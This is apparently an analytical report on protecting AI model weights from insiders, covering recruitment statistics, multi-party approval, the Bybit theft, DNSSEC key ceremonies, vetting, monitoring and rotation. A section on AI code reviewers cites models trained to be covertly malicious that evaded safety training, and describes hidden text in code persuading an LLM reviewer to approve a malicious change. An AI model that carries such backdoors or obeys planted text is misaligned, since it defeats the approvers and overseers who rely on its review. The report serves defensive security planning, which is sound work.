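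These calculations treat the spies in Herbig's study as typical, but she acknowledges that some cases have never become public and that the authorities have not uncovered others. Spies who hide well are less likely to be in her data, and there are reasons to think that recruits hide better than volunteers.

The true share of recruits could be well above 42%, because volunteers risk being caught while they look for a buyer. At least 58 of the people in Herbig's data first contacted a foreign embassy, even though newspapers had widely reported that the FBI watched the entrances of likely embassies and tried to tap their phones. In the 1980s many young enlisted servicemen tried to sell secrets, and the authorities stopped 39% of that decade's spies before they had passed anything on. Jaros and colleagues studied 83 people, 28 of whom dealt at some point with an undercover agent or informant.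 A recruit doesn't have to look for a buyer, and may have a professional to explain how to avoid attention.

On the other hand, a recruit belongs to a network, and one arrest can expose several people. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman in Louisiana, collected American military information for a Chinese contact. He befriended Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, paid for his gambling trips to Las Vegas and let him believe that the information was going to Taiwan. The FBI found Kuo's name in an address book while secretly searching the home of another Chinese agent, and began following Kuo. It arrested him in 2008 at the house of James Fondren, another Defense Department official who was selling him reports, which led it to investigate Fondren. A volunteer who worked alone and sold nothing for a few years would not have been exposed this way.

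It isn't clear which bias is larger, and small samples make it harder to tell. The Washington Times (2008) reported that only two of the 11 most recent spies in an earlier study in the series had been recruits, and that Herbig warned 11 cases were too few to establish a trend.

The data also leave out everyone who turned down a foreign service. Calculating s requires the number of people foreign services approached, not just the number who agreed, and calculating p requires the number of honest employees who had similar access. Most of these people also worked in places unlike an AI company. Many were soldiers or civil servants with security clearances, and many spied for the Soviet Union, which no longer exists. At a CISAC (2017) event at Stanford, Sagan said that he and Matthew Bunn, a Harvard nuclear security specialist, had started a book on insider threats because they realised good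 empirical work was lacking.

### Which input decides the result

Bunn and Sagan began by disagreeing about a similar calculation. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards at nuclear plants could backfire, partly because a larger force is more likely to include somebody working for the terrorists. Bunn (2004) agreed with that point in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, but replied that a very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. The same is true of an enclave team, since a company with only two controllers would have nobody to check a change when one was ill.

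Bunn also showed that a small change in such a calculation can reverse its result. Sagan had assumed that each extra guard made every guard less effective by 15 percentage points, so a force of six was useless. Bunn reduced each guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, and the force never became useless. With a reduction of 5%, the force's total effectiveness rose to almost 100% and stayed there. He found no public data to show which version was right.

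The formulas for insiders are open to the same objection, because people do not turn independently. A round of layoffs or a bitter argument over safety could raise p for the whole company at once. Insiders would then come in clusters, with none in many years and several in a few, so the chance of at least one in an average year would be lower than the formula gives. But the expected number of volunteers would still be Np, so a smaller group would still produce fewer of them.

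The result depends mainly on the ratio of volunteers to successful recruits that the company would have had without isolation. At ten volunteers per recruit, removing broad access is a large gain even if the controllers become somewhat easier to recruit. At one volunteer per ten recruits, the gain is small, and any increase in the recruiter's success or the damage done could cancel it. Herbig's figures suggest a little over one volunteer per recruit.

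After isolation, almost all of the remaining risk comes from recruitment. With 20 controllers, a p of 0.1% and five recruitment attempts that each have a 2% chance of success, the yearly chance of an insider is 11.4%. Cutting the group to ten lowers that chance only to 10.5%, while keeping all 20 and halving the recruiter's success rate lowers it to 6.8%. Once a company has reduced its controllers to a few dozen, it will usually lower the risk more by making each of them harder to recruit, or less useful to a recruiter, than by removing a few more.

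## Whether shared authority stops one person from acting alone

Requiring multi-party approval for dangerous actions makes any one controller less useful to a recruiter. Such an action takes effect only when two or more authorised people approve it, so a recruiter who has won over one controller must still recruit another or trick an honest one into approving.

### How a company can divide authority

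Most companies start by requiring two-person approval in software. The code repository blocks a change until a second person approves it, and the key-management system can do the same for policy edits. But a dishonest administrator who can turn that rule off can still act alone.

Splitting a key makes the rule harder to turn off. The company divides a secret key among n people so that any k of them can use it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. When two holders are needed, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one holder learns nothing about the key, but two points determine the line. For three holders a parabola replaces the line, and in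 general k points determine a curve of degree k − 1. If the key needs three holders out of five, an outsider has to get shares from three people, and the company can lose two shares and still use the key.

When the holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on one machine for a moment, and whoever controls that machine can copy it. A company can avoid this by giving each person a separate key and having the system count valid signatures.

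Neither arrangement can cover every use of the weights. Servers start and restart at all hours, so the key-management system has to release the decryption key automatically. People can share authority over the key-release policy, but machines then apply it thousands of times without human approval. If a malicious program gets onto the approved list, it receives the key just as a legitimate program would.

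A company can also separate the people who write enclave code from those who sign releases and those who edit the policy. A dishonest author then has to get a bad change past all three groups. But if the signers only check that a review took place, their approval adds nothing to the reviewers' approval. Policy administrators can also still grant decryption without touching the code, so policy edits need their own multi-party approval. Separation also takes more people. If each of the three groups needs two approvers and one spare, there are nine controllers, but an outsider might need to compromise only two of the three in the policy group.

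The last tool is delay, such as RAND's 24-hour wait for code changes at SL4, which gives honest colleagues time to object. But delay can hold up an urgent fix. The US government standard on which Thiergart and colleagues base their draft warns organisations to consider this problem when they require two approvals for actions that may be urgent. A sensible compromise is to delay changes that give a program access to the key but let changes that remove access take effect at once. An administrator could then withdraw a flawed enclave version immediately, and a dishonest administrator could at worst use that power to shut the service down.

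### What a second approver is worth

Suppose a company has 20 controllers, and each has a 1% chance a year of becoming corrupt by any route, including recruitment. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. To find the chance of at least two, we also subtract the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.99^20 − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 ≈ 1.7%

If any two controllers can release the weights together, requiring a second approval therefore cuts the risk by a factor of almost 11. This assumes that controllers become corrupt independently. Suppose instead that one corrupt controller in ten can get whatever other approvals the theft requires. The second approver might be a friend, might obey the same corrupt manager, or might approve without reading the request. The probability of having exactly one corrupt controller in a given year is 16.5%, and theft would now succeed in a tenth of those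 cases. That adds about 1.7 percentage points to the annual risk, roughly doubling it.

| Approvals needed | If compromises are independent | If one compromise in ten brings in the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Two | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.1% |

Adding a third approver helps a lot in the middle column but only modestly in the last. When some compromises spread from one approver to another, extra approvals mostly protect against several approvers being compromised independently, which was already rare.

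The effect is stronger when controllers are more honest. If each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the probability of two independent compromises is only about 0.02%, roughly a hundredth of the chance of at least one. If one compromise in ten spreads to a second controller, the probability rises to about 0.2%. As long as a tenth of compromises defeat the second approval, it can't reduce the risk by more than about a factor of ten, however trustworthy the individuals are. A company with trustworthy approvers should therefore worry more about what they have in common than about adding more of them.

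The yearly figures also understate the risk from a patient recruiter, because a corrupt controller doesn't have to act straight away. If nobody leaves and nobody is caught, the chance that at least two of the 20 have become corrupt within five years is about 26%, compared with about 8% if each year is treated separately. However, two corrupt controllers can work together only if they know about each other. A volunteer takes a large risk by sounding out colleagues, but a foreign service that recruited both can introduce them.

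Limiting who may approve helps more here than it did when one person could act alone, because the risk now depends on the number of possible pairs. Twenty people form 190 pairs, while six form 15. If only six controllers could approve policy edits, the chance of two independent compromises among them would fall to about 0.15% a year. But six people are more likely to share an office, a manager and a set of tools, so a compromise of one may be more likely to spread to the others.

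### Three signatures at Bybit

The calculation counts dishonest people. The largest cryptocurrency theft on record up to that time needed no dishonest approvers at all.

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its customers' money in a wallet that required at least three signatures per transfer. Thieves took more than $1.4 billion from it on 21 February 2025 (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). The signers used a web application made by another company, Safe, and forensic investigators found that the attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*). Working during the developer's normal hours helped the attackers avoid detection (Wilson Center, *The Bybit Heist*). The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean state group.

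The attackers changed the application so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the application saved a copy of the real request, sent a different one to be signed, and put the original back on display. The substituted request replaced the program that governed the wallet, so the attackers could control the wallet without any more signatures.

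All three signers relied on the same screen, although each also had to confirm the request on a separate device, which was a chance to catch the fraud. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in *Communications of the ACM*, says the signers approved the request without checking the full details on that device. That is fair, but the details were hard to read. Rivas and colleagues show that the most important difference was a single field that changed from 0 to 1, among long strings of characters, and that Bybit had legitimately signed a request of the same type in January. A careful signer might well have approved this one too.

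An enclave approver is in much the same position. A reviewer reads a source change on a web page, but the key-release policy lists a fingerprint, a string of characters that people can't interpret. If someone tampered with the review page, two honest people could approve the fingerprint of a different program. A reproducible build would normally expose the mismatch, but if both builders used the same corrupted tools, their builds would contain the same hidden code and match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that some enclave build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have altered them.

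Two of the remedies that Rivas and colleagues suggest for Bybit would also suit an enclave. One is a simpler wallet that can only make ordinary transfers, and so could not have replaced its own program. The other is an automatic check of each transaction against fixed rules. A key-management system could similarly refuse any policy edit that allows decryption outside an enclave, however many people have signed it. Somebody would have to write that rule, but an outsider could then no longer bypass it by deceiving the approvers when they sign.

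### Why extra guards can make things worse

Bybit's shared screen was a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. Scott Sagan's argument about guards at nuclear plants starts from the same problem. He warns that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact" (quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*).

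Sagan's simplest example is a jet. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. If 40% of engine failures were this destructive, as Sagan supposes, adding engines would eventually make the aircraft more dangerous. He reports that Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more.

Whether an extra approver adds risk depends on what the company changes. Raising the number of signatures required from two to three gives nobody a new way to steal the weights. Keeping the requirement at two but making 30 people eligible instead of 20 raises the chance of two independent compromises from 1.7% to 3.6% a year. Unlike a guard who can open a gate alone, a new approver adds risk mainly by widening the choice of accomplices. Companies often add eligible approvers so that work doesn't stop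 during holidays, and may not notice that they are weakening the rule.

People also take less care when they know that someone else is checking. Sagan calls this "social shirking" and says engineers can overlook it because mechanical parts don't behave differently when they have backups. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. He suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure. A company can reduce shirking by giving its approvers different jobs. One could read the source code, another could rebuild the program, and a third could compare the result with the policy, so that none of them can assume a colleague has already done the work.

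Sagan's last concern is that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. He reads the 1986 Challenger disaster this way. Engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal in the shuttle's rocket, but managers approved the launch after an official reminded them that there was a second seal behind the first, though the cold affected both. Other writers blame pressure to launch or NASA's habit of accepting small deviations, so the example is open to dispute. Still, a manager could plausibly skip a background check on one approver because another will review requests too.

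Norman adds that dedicated employees bypass rules that get in their way, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. The equivalent on an enclave team would be two overworked engineers who agree to approve each other's changes on request. Neither is disloyal, but an outsider who recruited one would also get the other's approval.

There is little evidence of how large these effects are. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force and found that security improved as the force grew, then declined as it outgrew the organisation's ability to supervise it. Shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence alone did not, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it can't show how often the argument applies, because Ghaffarzadegan built the model from Sagan's assumptions instead of real guards'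 behaviour. Bunn pointed out that a two-person rule needs enough staff (Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule) and recommended measuring guards' performance in mock attacks. An AI company could similarly submit harmless test changes with planted flaws and record how often its second approver catches what the first one missed.

### Whether an AI system can be the second party

AI systems already review code at some developers, including Anthropic. Counting one as the second approver would be convenient because it would read every line at any hour, and nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, observe that AI systems also don't act on grievances against their managers.

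They nevertheless think an AI system can be an insider. For them, a human insider is a person whose conduct breaks trust and could cause harm, and they argue that this definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". They cite experiments in which researchers trained language models to behave in covertly malicious ways, and later safety training neither detected nor removed the behavior. They also caution that apparent deceit in a model may be an unintended result of ambiguous instructions. Whether the deceit is real hardly matters for an approval rule, because a reviewer that lets a bad change through has failed whatever the reason.

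An AI reviewer's independence depends largely on who can influence it. Anyone who can write its instructions, choose which files it sees or replace it with another version has some control over its approval. If that person also writes enclave code, the two approvals come from one party. An author without such access could still hide text in the code that persuades the reviewer to approve it. Thiergart and colleagues list "inputs designed to compromise LLM [large language model]-based code review" among the malicious patterns a company should screen for. They admit that the best available defences do not work against sophisticated attackers.

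If the same model writes and reviews code, both copies are likely to miss the same mistakes because they have the same training, even if nobody interferes. Their agreement is closer to one person reading a document twice than to two people reading it. A model from another developer, run by a separate team, would be more independent, though models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses. There is also a conflict of interest if a model reviews the code that keeps its own weights from leaving.

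The safest arrangement lets an AI reviewer block a change but doesn't count its approval towards the required number. A corrupted reviewer could then delay work, but it couldn't help a dishonest author get a change through. The human approvers might still check less carefully because the AI has already reviewed the change, which is Sagan's problem again. They could partly avoid this by recording their decisions before they see the AI's. If AI systems come to write most of an enclave's code, the human author may understand it little better than the reviewer does, so the company would need two people who have actually read it.

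### Spreading authority across organisations

If two approvers work at the same company, one executive can usually give both of them the same order. The people who protect the internet's address system avoid this by using approvers who work for somebody else.

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Its security extensions, DNSSEC, use a chain of digital signatures to prove that nobody has altered the answers. The chain begins with a single root key, and someone who misused it could help send people to false websites. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, typically holds four ceremonies a year at which the root key signs the next keys in the chain, according to ICANN's *Inside the Room*. The key stays in tamper-resistant devices that are never connected to a network and can destroy it if they detect interference, according to a participant's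 account in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

ICANN needs three of seven outside experts, called crypto officers, to activate a device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to come from organisationally separate parties that are not affiliated with ICANN, PTI (the ICANN affiliate that operates the key) or Verisign (the company that maintains the root of the DNS). Each of two sites has seven officers, and seven more people hold shares for recovering the system after a disaster. According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, recovery takes five of those seven, and other people control the safes and the hardware.

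The 21 holders come from 17 countries, including Chile, China, Sweden, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them all by name, so an intelligence service can look them up. Publishing these names is less dangerous than publishing a list of enclave controllers would be, because an officer can't use the key from home. An attacker would need three officers from the same site in a guarded room, with staff to open the safes and witnesses watching. No employer or government has authority over enough officers to order them to do this.

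Spreading authority so widely makes the system slow. ICANN planned its first replacement of the root key for 2017 but delayed it until October 2018 because many network operators weren't ready. It then planned to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the in-person ceremonies, according to Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. ICANN generated another key in 2023 but had to retire it because the devices that held it had reached the end of their supported life, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. The second replacement took place as planned on 11 October 2026, although some systems reportedly had problems, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

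Part of this slowness is a deliberate safeguard. Many servers that look up names accept a new root key automatically, but only after they have been receiving it, signed by the current key, for 30 days. A false key would have to be publicly visible for a month before those servers accepted it.

An AI company couldn't hold an international ceremony for every software update, but it could hold one for rare decisions, such as changing who may edit the key-release policy. Outside holders might come from a customer, an auditor or another company. They would need enough technical knowledge to refuse a bad request, or they would just sign whatever the staff put in front of them. The DNS comparison is also limited because ICANN can replace a stolen root key and someone may notice a false signature, whereas a company can't recall stolen weights and may never learn of the theft.

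### Destroying the administrator's access

Apple took a more drastic approach with the system that backs up customers' passwords. A customer who loses every device can recover the passwords with a security code. To stop a thief or an Apple employee from trying every possible code, clusters of tamper-resistant devices count the attempts, and each device in a cluster checks the count separately. A majority must agree before the cluster releases a record, and after ten failed attempts the cluster destroys the record.

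An administrator who could change the devices' software could remove the limit. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* states that it has destroyed the cards that allowed such changes, and that any attempt to alter the software makes the cluster delete its key. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (CircleID, 2016) that Apple had put the cards through a blender. He pointed out that this spared the company from deciding who could use them, how to check a request and what to tell foreign governments.

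Destroying the cards protects against recruitment better than any approval rule, because nobody with that power is left to recruit. Outsiders have to take Apple's word that it destroyed every card. Bellovin worried mainly about the devices, which are still computers running complicated code. If they had a flaw, he wrote, "Apple may never know, but vital secrets will be stolen." Without the cards, Apple also can't install a repair on an existing cluster. It would presumably have to build a new one and ask customers to enrol again, which could take much longer than an ordinary update.

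Apple can tolerate losing a cluster because most customers still have their passwords on a phone or laptop and can make a new backup when Apple tells them the old one is gone. An AI company that lost the only key to its only copy of a model would lose everything it had spent on training. RAND accepts this risk at SL5, where nobody can recover a lost key. A company that wants a spare copy has to protect it with a different key or keep it in a guarded vault, and the people who control the spare become new targets.

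An AI enclave also changes more often than a device that counts password attempts. If nobody could edit the key-release policy, the company could not move its weights to an improved version of the program or withdraw a version with a serious flaw. The company could write a succession rule into the enclave, so that the old version releases the key to a new one only after, say, three of five holders have signed the new version and 30 days have passed. A new DNS root key gains trust in a similar way. But the holders would then be controllers again, and a known flaw would stay in place for at least a month.

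Even with no policy administrator, some people could still change the system. Apple's engineers write the software on customers' phones, and a malicious update could presumably capture a security code as the customer typed it, without accessing the cluster. At an AI company, the chip makers and the people who wrote the first version of the enclave would keep whatever power they had built in. The system would not protect a plaintext copy left over from training.

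## How far vetting, monitoring and rotation protect a small group

A company with ten controllers can protect each of them individually. If it spent $100,000 on a thorough investigation of each person and added $500,000 a year to each salary, it would pay $1 million up front and $5 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Doing the same for 1,000 employees would cost $100 million up front and $500 million a year. Security staff can also get to know ten people well enough to notice when one seems frightened or short of money.

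Mistakes in judging who is trustworthy are also less likely to lead to a leak in a small group. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo used an example to explain his doubt about finding 50 trustworthy employees. If a chief executive were 98% sure of each of them and gave them all access to the weights, there would still be almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With ten employees and the same confidence, the chance is 18%. That is still too high for something so valuable, so the company has to do better than 98%, and it may not know whether it has. Martin and Mercer call personnel security an immature discipline and warn that there is limited evidence that many of its practices work.

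### Why screening mostly flags honest people

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gives the clearest account of what screening can do. The Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. Examiners can set the test either to catch most of the spies or to clear most of the loyal employees. The last column of the table below applies the Council's error rates to a team of 20 honest controllers.

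| Setting of the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Failures among 20 honest controllers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 3 |
| Avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | Usually none |

On the first setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy, because the test wrongly fails 16% of loyal employees and there are 999 of them for every spy. The second setting passes nearly all loyal employees but misses eight out of ten spies. The same problem affects any test for something rare, including a psychological questionnaire or a program that scores employees' messages.

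Testing a smaller group doesn't make a failed test more reliable, but it leaves fewer failures to investigate, and a company can look properly into the finances and contacts of three people. If outsiders are already trying to recruit the controllers, someone who fails is also more likely to be a spy. With one spy per 100 people instead of one per 1,000, about one in 21 people who failed would be a spy.

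The Council advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors who screen for rare diseases can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but the Council found no such test for spies. Three honest controllers might therefore stay under suspicion indefinitely. If the company removed them, it would lose 16% of its honest controllers in every round of testing.

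The spies a company most needs to catch are also the most likely to pass a polygraph test, because a foreign intelligence service can train them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his. American law also bars most private employers from using the polygraph. The Council thought the test might still deter some people who believed it worked, but warned that managers who believed this might relax their other precautions.

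Ordinary background checks have a different weakness, because they cover only past conduct. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Employers had checked the backgrounds of 64% of the fraudsters before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing wrong. Some fraudsters had presumably not offended before. Others may have had no record because a former employer dismissed them quietly. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* notes that employers referred only 54% of the cases in the 2026 survey to the police, down from 69% in 2008.

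Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, in their guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, use the case of Leonid Smirnov to show that a trusted employee can steal. Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years and had his colleagues' trust when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Vetting may be more useful for learning what pressures a new controller is under, such as a large debt, than for predicting who will steal.

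### What the Personnel Reliability Program does

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) for nuclear weapons duties, which RAND uses as its model at SL4, relies on more than one check. The Department of Defense sets out the program's rules in *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015).

An officer called the certifying official decides whether each person may do the work. The official reviews the person's security clearance investigation and personnel file, gets advice from medical staff who have read the health records, and interviews the person. Everyone in the programme is subject to drug testing, and some people in nuclear command and control also face random polygraphs. The government repeats the background investigation every five years. Between investigations, the official must observe each person frequently, and everyone must report anything that might affect their own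 reliability or a colleague's.

An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them for up to three months, and extend the suspension to a year, without starting the removal process. A more senior officer must agree to permanent removal. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists the grounds that make removal compulsory, including drug dealing, severe addiction, the loss of a security clearance, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person.

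From 1975 to 1990 the programme removed roughly 3–5% of its certified personnel each year. At 4%, a company with 20 controllers would lose about four every five years. Most removals were for drink, drugs, psychological problems or misconduct, so the rate doesn't indicate how many spies the programme found. The rate also reflects the armed forces of the time. In the latest survey cited in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, 9% of American military personnel said they had used drugs in the past year.

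The programme's best-known recent failure came to light at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in January 2014. During a drug investigation, the Air Force discovered that dozens of nuclear missile officers had shared answers to a proficiency test or had known about the cheating and kept quiet. Missile crews are in the programme's stricter category, and its rules required them all to report colleagues. They evidently feared a bad score or their friends' anger more than the rules. The Defense Department reviewed its whole nuclear force that year, and GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* tracks 247 recommendations from the reviews.

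Paperwork can also take the place of judgement. The Defense Department's manual now forbids units to add their own requirements, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* describes its latest revision as an attempt to simplify the process so officials can decide more efficiently.

A company that copied the programme would get only some of its protection. ClearanceJobs notes that the programme's list of things to consider does not include foreign influence. This matters little to the military, because everybody in the programme already has a security clearance, which involves an investigation of foreign ties. A private company can't issue clearances, so its version would cover problems such as drinking and stress but not foreign influence. The company would also have much weaker rights to see medical records.

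The power to remove people also needs limits. An executive who wanted a dangerous change approved could declare a loss of confidence in the one controller who refused. The Army and Navy let people respond to such a decision in writing, and the Navy also allows an appeal. A company should at least have someone outside the controller's chain of command review every removal, and hold any disputed change until that person decides.

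### Warning signs that colleagues saw

Colleagues are often the first to notice that something is wrong. Bunn and Sagan cite research by Andrew Moore and colleagues (2008) on people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems. Supervisors or co-workers had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of the saboteurs before the attack, but the organisations had ignored it. In the ACFE survey, 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one warning sign. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo also said that somebody usually suspects a recruited insider, and that whether they report it is critical.

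These percentages come from people who turned out to be guilty, and nobody counted the honest employees who behaved the same way. Suppose 97% of saboteurs and 20% of honest employees do something that worries a colleague in a given year. If one person in 1,000 is a saboteur, only about one in 200 of the employees who worry a colleague will be guilty, which is close to the proportion for the polygraph. A single sign is therefore a reason to talk to an employee, but hardly ever enough to accuse them.

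More often, nobody has that conversation. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and superiors. Removing him would have required a long, tiresome procedure, the army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared being accused of discriminating against a Muslim. He was also about to transfer to another base, so his superiors would no longer have to deal with him. His written evaluations were all positive. When an FBI-led task force looked into his emails to a suspected terrorist, it relied on those evaluations and spoke to nobody who knew him.

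An enclave team would have some of the same reasons to stay silent. If only six people can keep the service running, a manager will hesitate to suspend one of them over a vague worry. Reports are also hard to keep anonymous in a team of six, since the suspect can probably guess who made them. The company could offer a contact outside the team who accepts small concerns and doesn't automatically open an investigation. In ACFE's survey, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees.

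Managers may also trust a small, carefully chosen team too much. Bunn and Sagan's first lesson is that organisations should not assume serious insider threats happen only elsewhere. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, received death threats in 1984 after ordering an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. Her security staff prepared for an attack from outside, and she refused to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Two of them, including her favourite, shot her that October. Treating every Sikh guard as a suspect would have been unjust, but the case shows that a leader's affection for someone is weak evidence of that person's loyalty.

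Controllers also know better than most people how the company would catch them. Robert Hanssen worked in the part of the FBI that hunted spies and searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anybody was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that people who know most about an organisation's defences need especially close supervision. At an AI company, somebody else should run the systems that monitor the controllers, who should not be able to read alerts about themselves.

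### What close monitoring costs

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017), written for US government agencies, treats employees' support as essential to a monitoring programme. It advises agencies to involve lawyers and officials responsible for privacy, civil liberties and whistleblowers from the start, and to explain that the aim is to monitor unusual behaviour, "not to monitor people". That distinction is hard to maintain in a team of six, where it is obvious who is behaving unusually.

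At an AI company, the most serious harm from monitoring may be that it discourages dissent. Recruiters can exploit a controller's belief that the company is too secretive or is moving too fast, so a security team might be tempted to watch anyone who holds such opinions. Employees would soon learn to keep quiet about them. Managers would then hear fewer objections to dangerous plans, and a controller with doubts could discuss them only with a sympathetic outsider, who might be a recruiter. A better rule is to monitor how controllers use their authority, including policy edits at odd hours, rather than their opinions. A complaint to a regulator should never count as a warning sign.

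Suspicion can also fall unfairly on particular groups. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph as examiners expect liars to. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, mishandled classified files, but prosecutors never proved their suspicion that he meant them for China. The judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him. An AI company that became known for treating its Chinese or Iranian engineers as suspects would lose good people, and those who stayed would be less likely to report an attempt to recruit them.

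Monitoring every controller in the same way avoids some of this. The company can also make up for the monitoring in ways that staff notice, by explaining what it collects, deleting the data after a fixed time and punishing managers who look at the data out of curiosity.

### Debts, threats and relatives abroad

The company could help with many of the problems that make a controller easy to recruit. In the sabotage cases that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. They recommend recognizing good work, dealing with bullying bosses and having complaint procedures that lead to action, none of which is expensive.

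Money problems are also cheap to solve for ten people. A company could offer interest-free loans and confidential financial advice, but employees will use them only if admitting to a debt doesn't end their careers. A controller who hides a gambling debt from the company gives a recruiter leverage. The PRP's suspension rule is a useful model because it allows somebody to be taken off sensitive work without being dismissed. A controller who reported a debt or a threat could hand over their authority for three months on full pay and then return. ACFE found that organisations with employee support programmes had median losses 36% lower than those without, but their frauds lasted just as long, so it is far from clear that the support reduced the losses.

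Working in a small team also puts strain on its members. Dumas (2001), in an article on nuclear forces, lists boredom, isolation and long periods of high stress among the causes of unreliability, and warns that giving a task to a group doesn't remove the danger. If two of six controllers must always be available to approve urgent changes, each is on call a third of the time on average.

Vetting does not protect against threats to an employee's family, and a two-person rule can fail if criminals threaten both employees' families at once. In 2004, thieves took about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves went to the managers' homes dressed as police officers and held their families hostage until the managers helped. Prosecutors later accused one manager of being part of the plot, but a court acquitted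 him.

A waiting period would have made that robbery harder. If a change to the key-release policy takes effect only after a day, kidnappers have to hold several families for a day while other controllers can see the request. Each controller could also have a duress code, which appears to work normally but alerts the security team, and a way to freeze their own authority at any hour without explaining why. These measures are useful only if anyone making threats knows that the controller can't comply quickly, so the company should be open about the delay even if it keeps the controllers' names secret.

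Relatives in an authoritarian country are the hardest case because the company can't protect them there. It can help them move, put the employee in touch with a government that may be able to do more, and promise that the employee won't lose their job for reporting a threat. It can also let people turn down a controller's role, without losing pay or standing, if they think it would put their family in danger. Decisions about who takes the role should depend on each person's situation. A rule based on nationality would exclude many people with no such relatives and miss citizens whose parents live in an authoritarian country.

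### Rotation and compulsory leave

A company can move controllers to other jobs after a fixed term instead of relying on the same people to stay trustworthy indefinitely. A foreign intelligence service that spends a year befriending a controller with a two-year term has at most a year left to use them. A successor may also notice an old enclave version that should have been removed from the approved list, or an exception that nobody can explain.

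Filling six controller posts for two-year terms takes 30 people over ten years, instead of six if nobody rotates. The company has to vet all 30 and teach each of them how its defences work. A state that wants to plant its own candidate gets 24 more vacancies. By the end of the decade, 24 former controllers know a great deal about the system. A new controller may also be a worse reviewer than one who has read the code for years.

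Whether rotation reduces the risk depends partly on how many approvals the company requires. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each controller has a 1% chance a year of becoming corrupt, independently of the others. Six permanent controllers serve 60 person-years in a decade, and so do 30 people with two-year terms. Either way, the chance that at least one becomes corrupt while in post is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. If one person can release the weights alone, a single corrupt controller is enough, so rotation does not lower the risk.

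Rotation helps when a theft needs two people, because it stops corrupt controllers from accumulating. With a permanent team of six, the chance that at least two are corrupt after ten years is about 11%. If the whole team changes every two years, the chance that any of the five teams contains two corrupt members is about 3%. This assumes everyone is honest on arrival. If slightly more than 3% of newcomers were already corrupt, the advantage would disappear, because rotation brings in many more newcomers. A company that can't vet newcomers well should therefore be wary of short terms.

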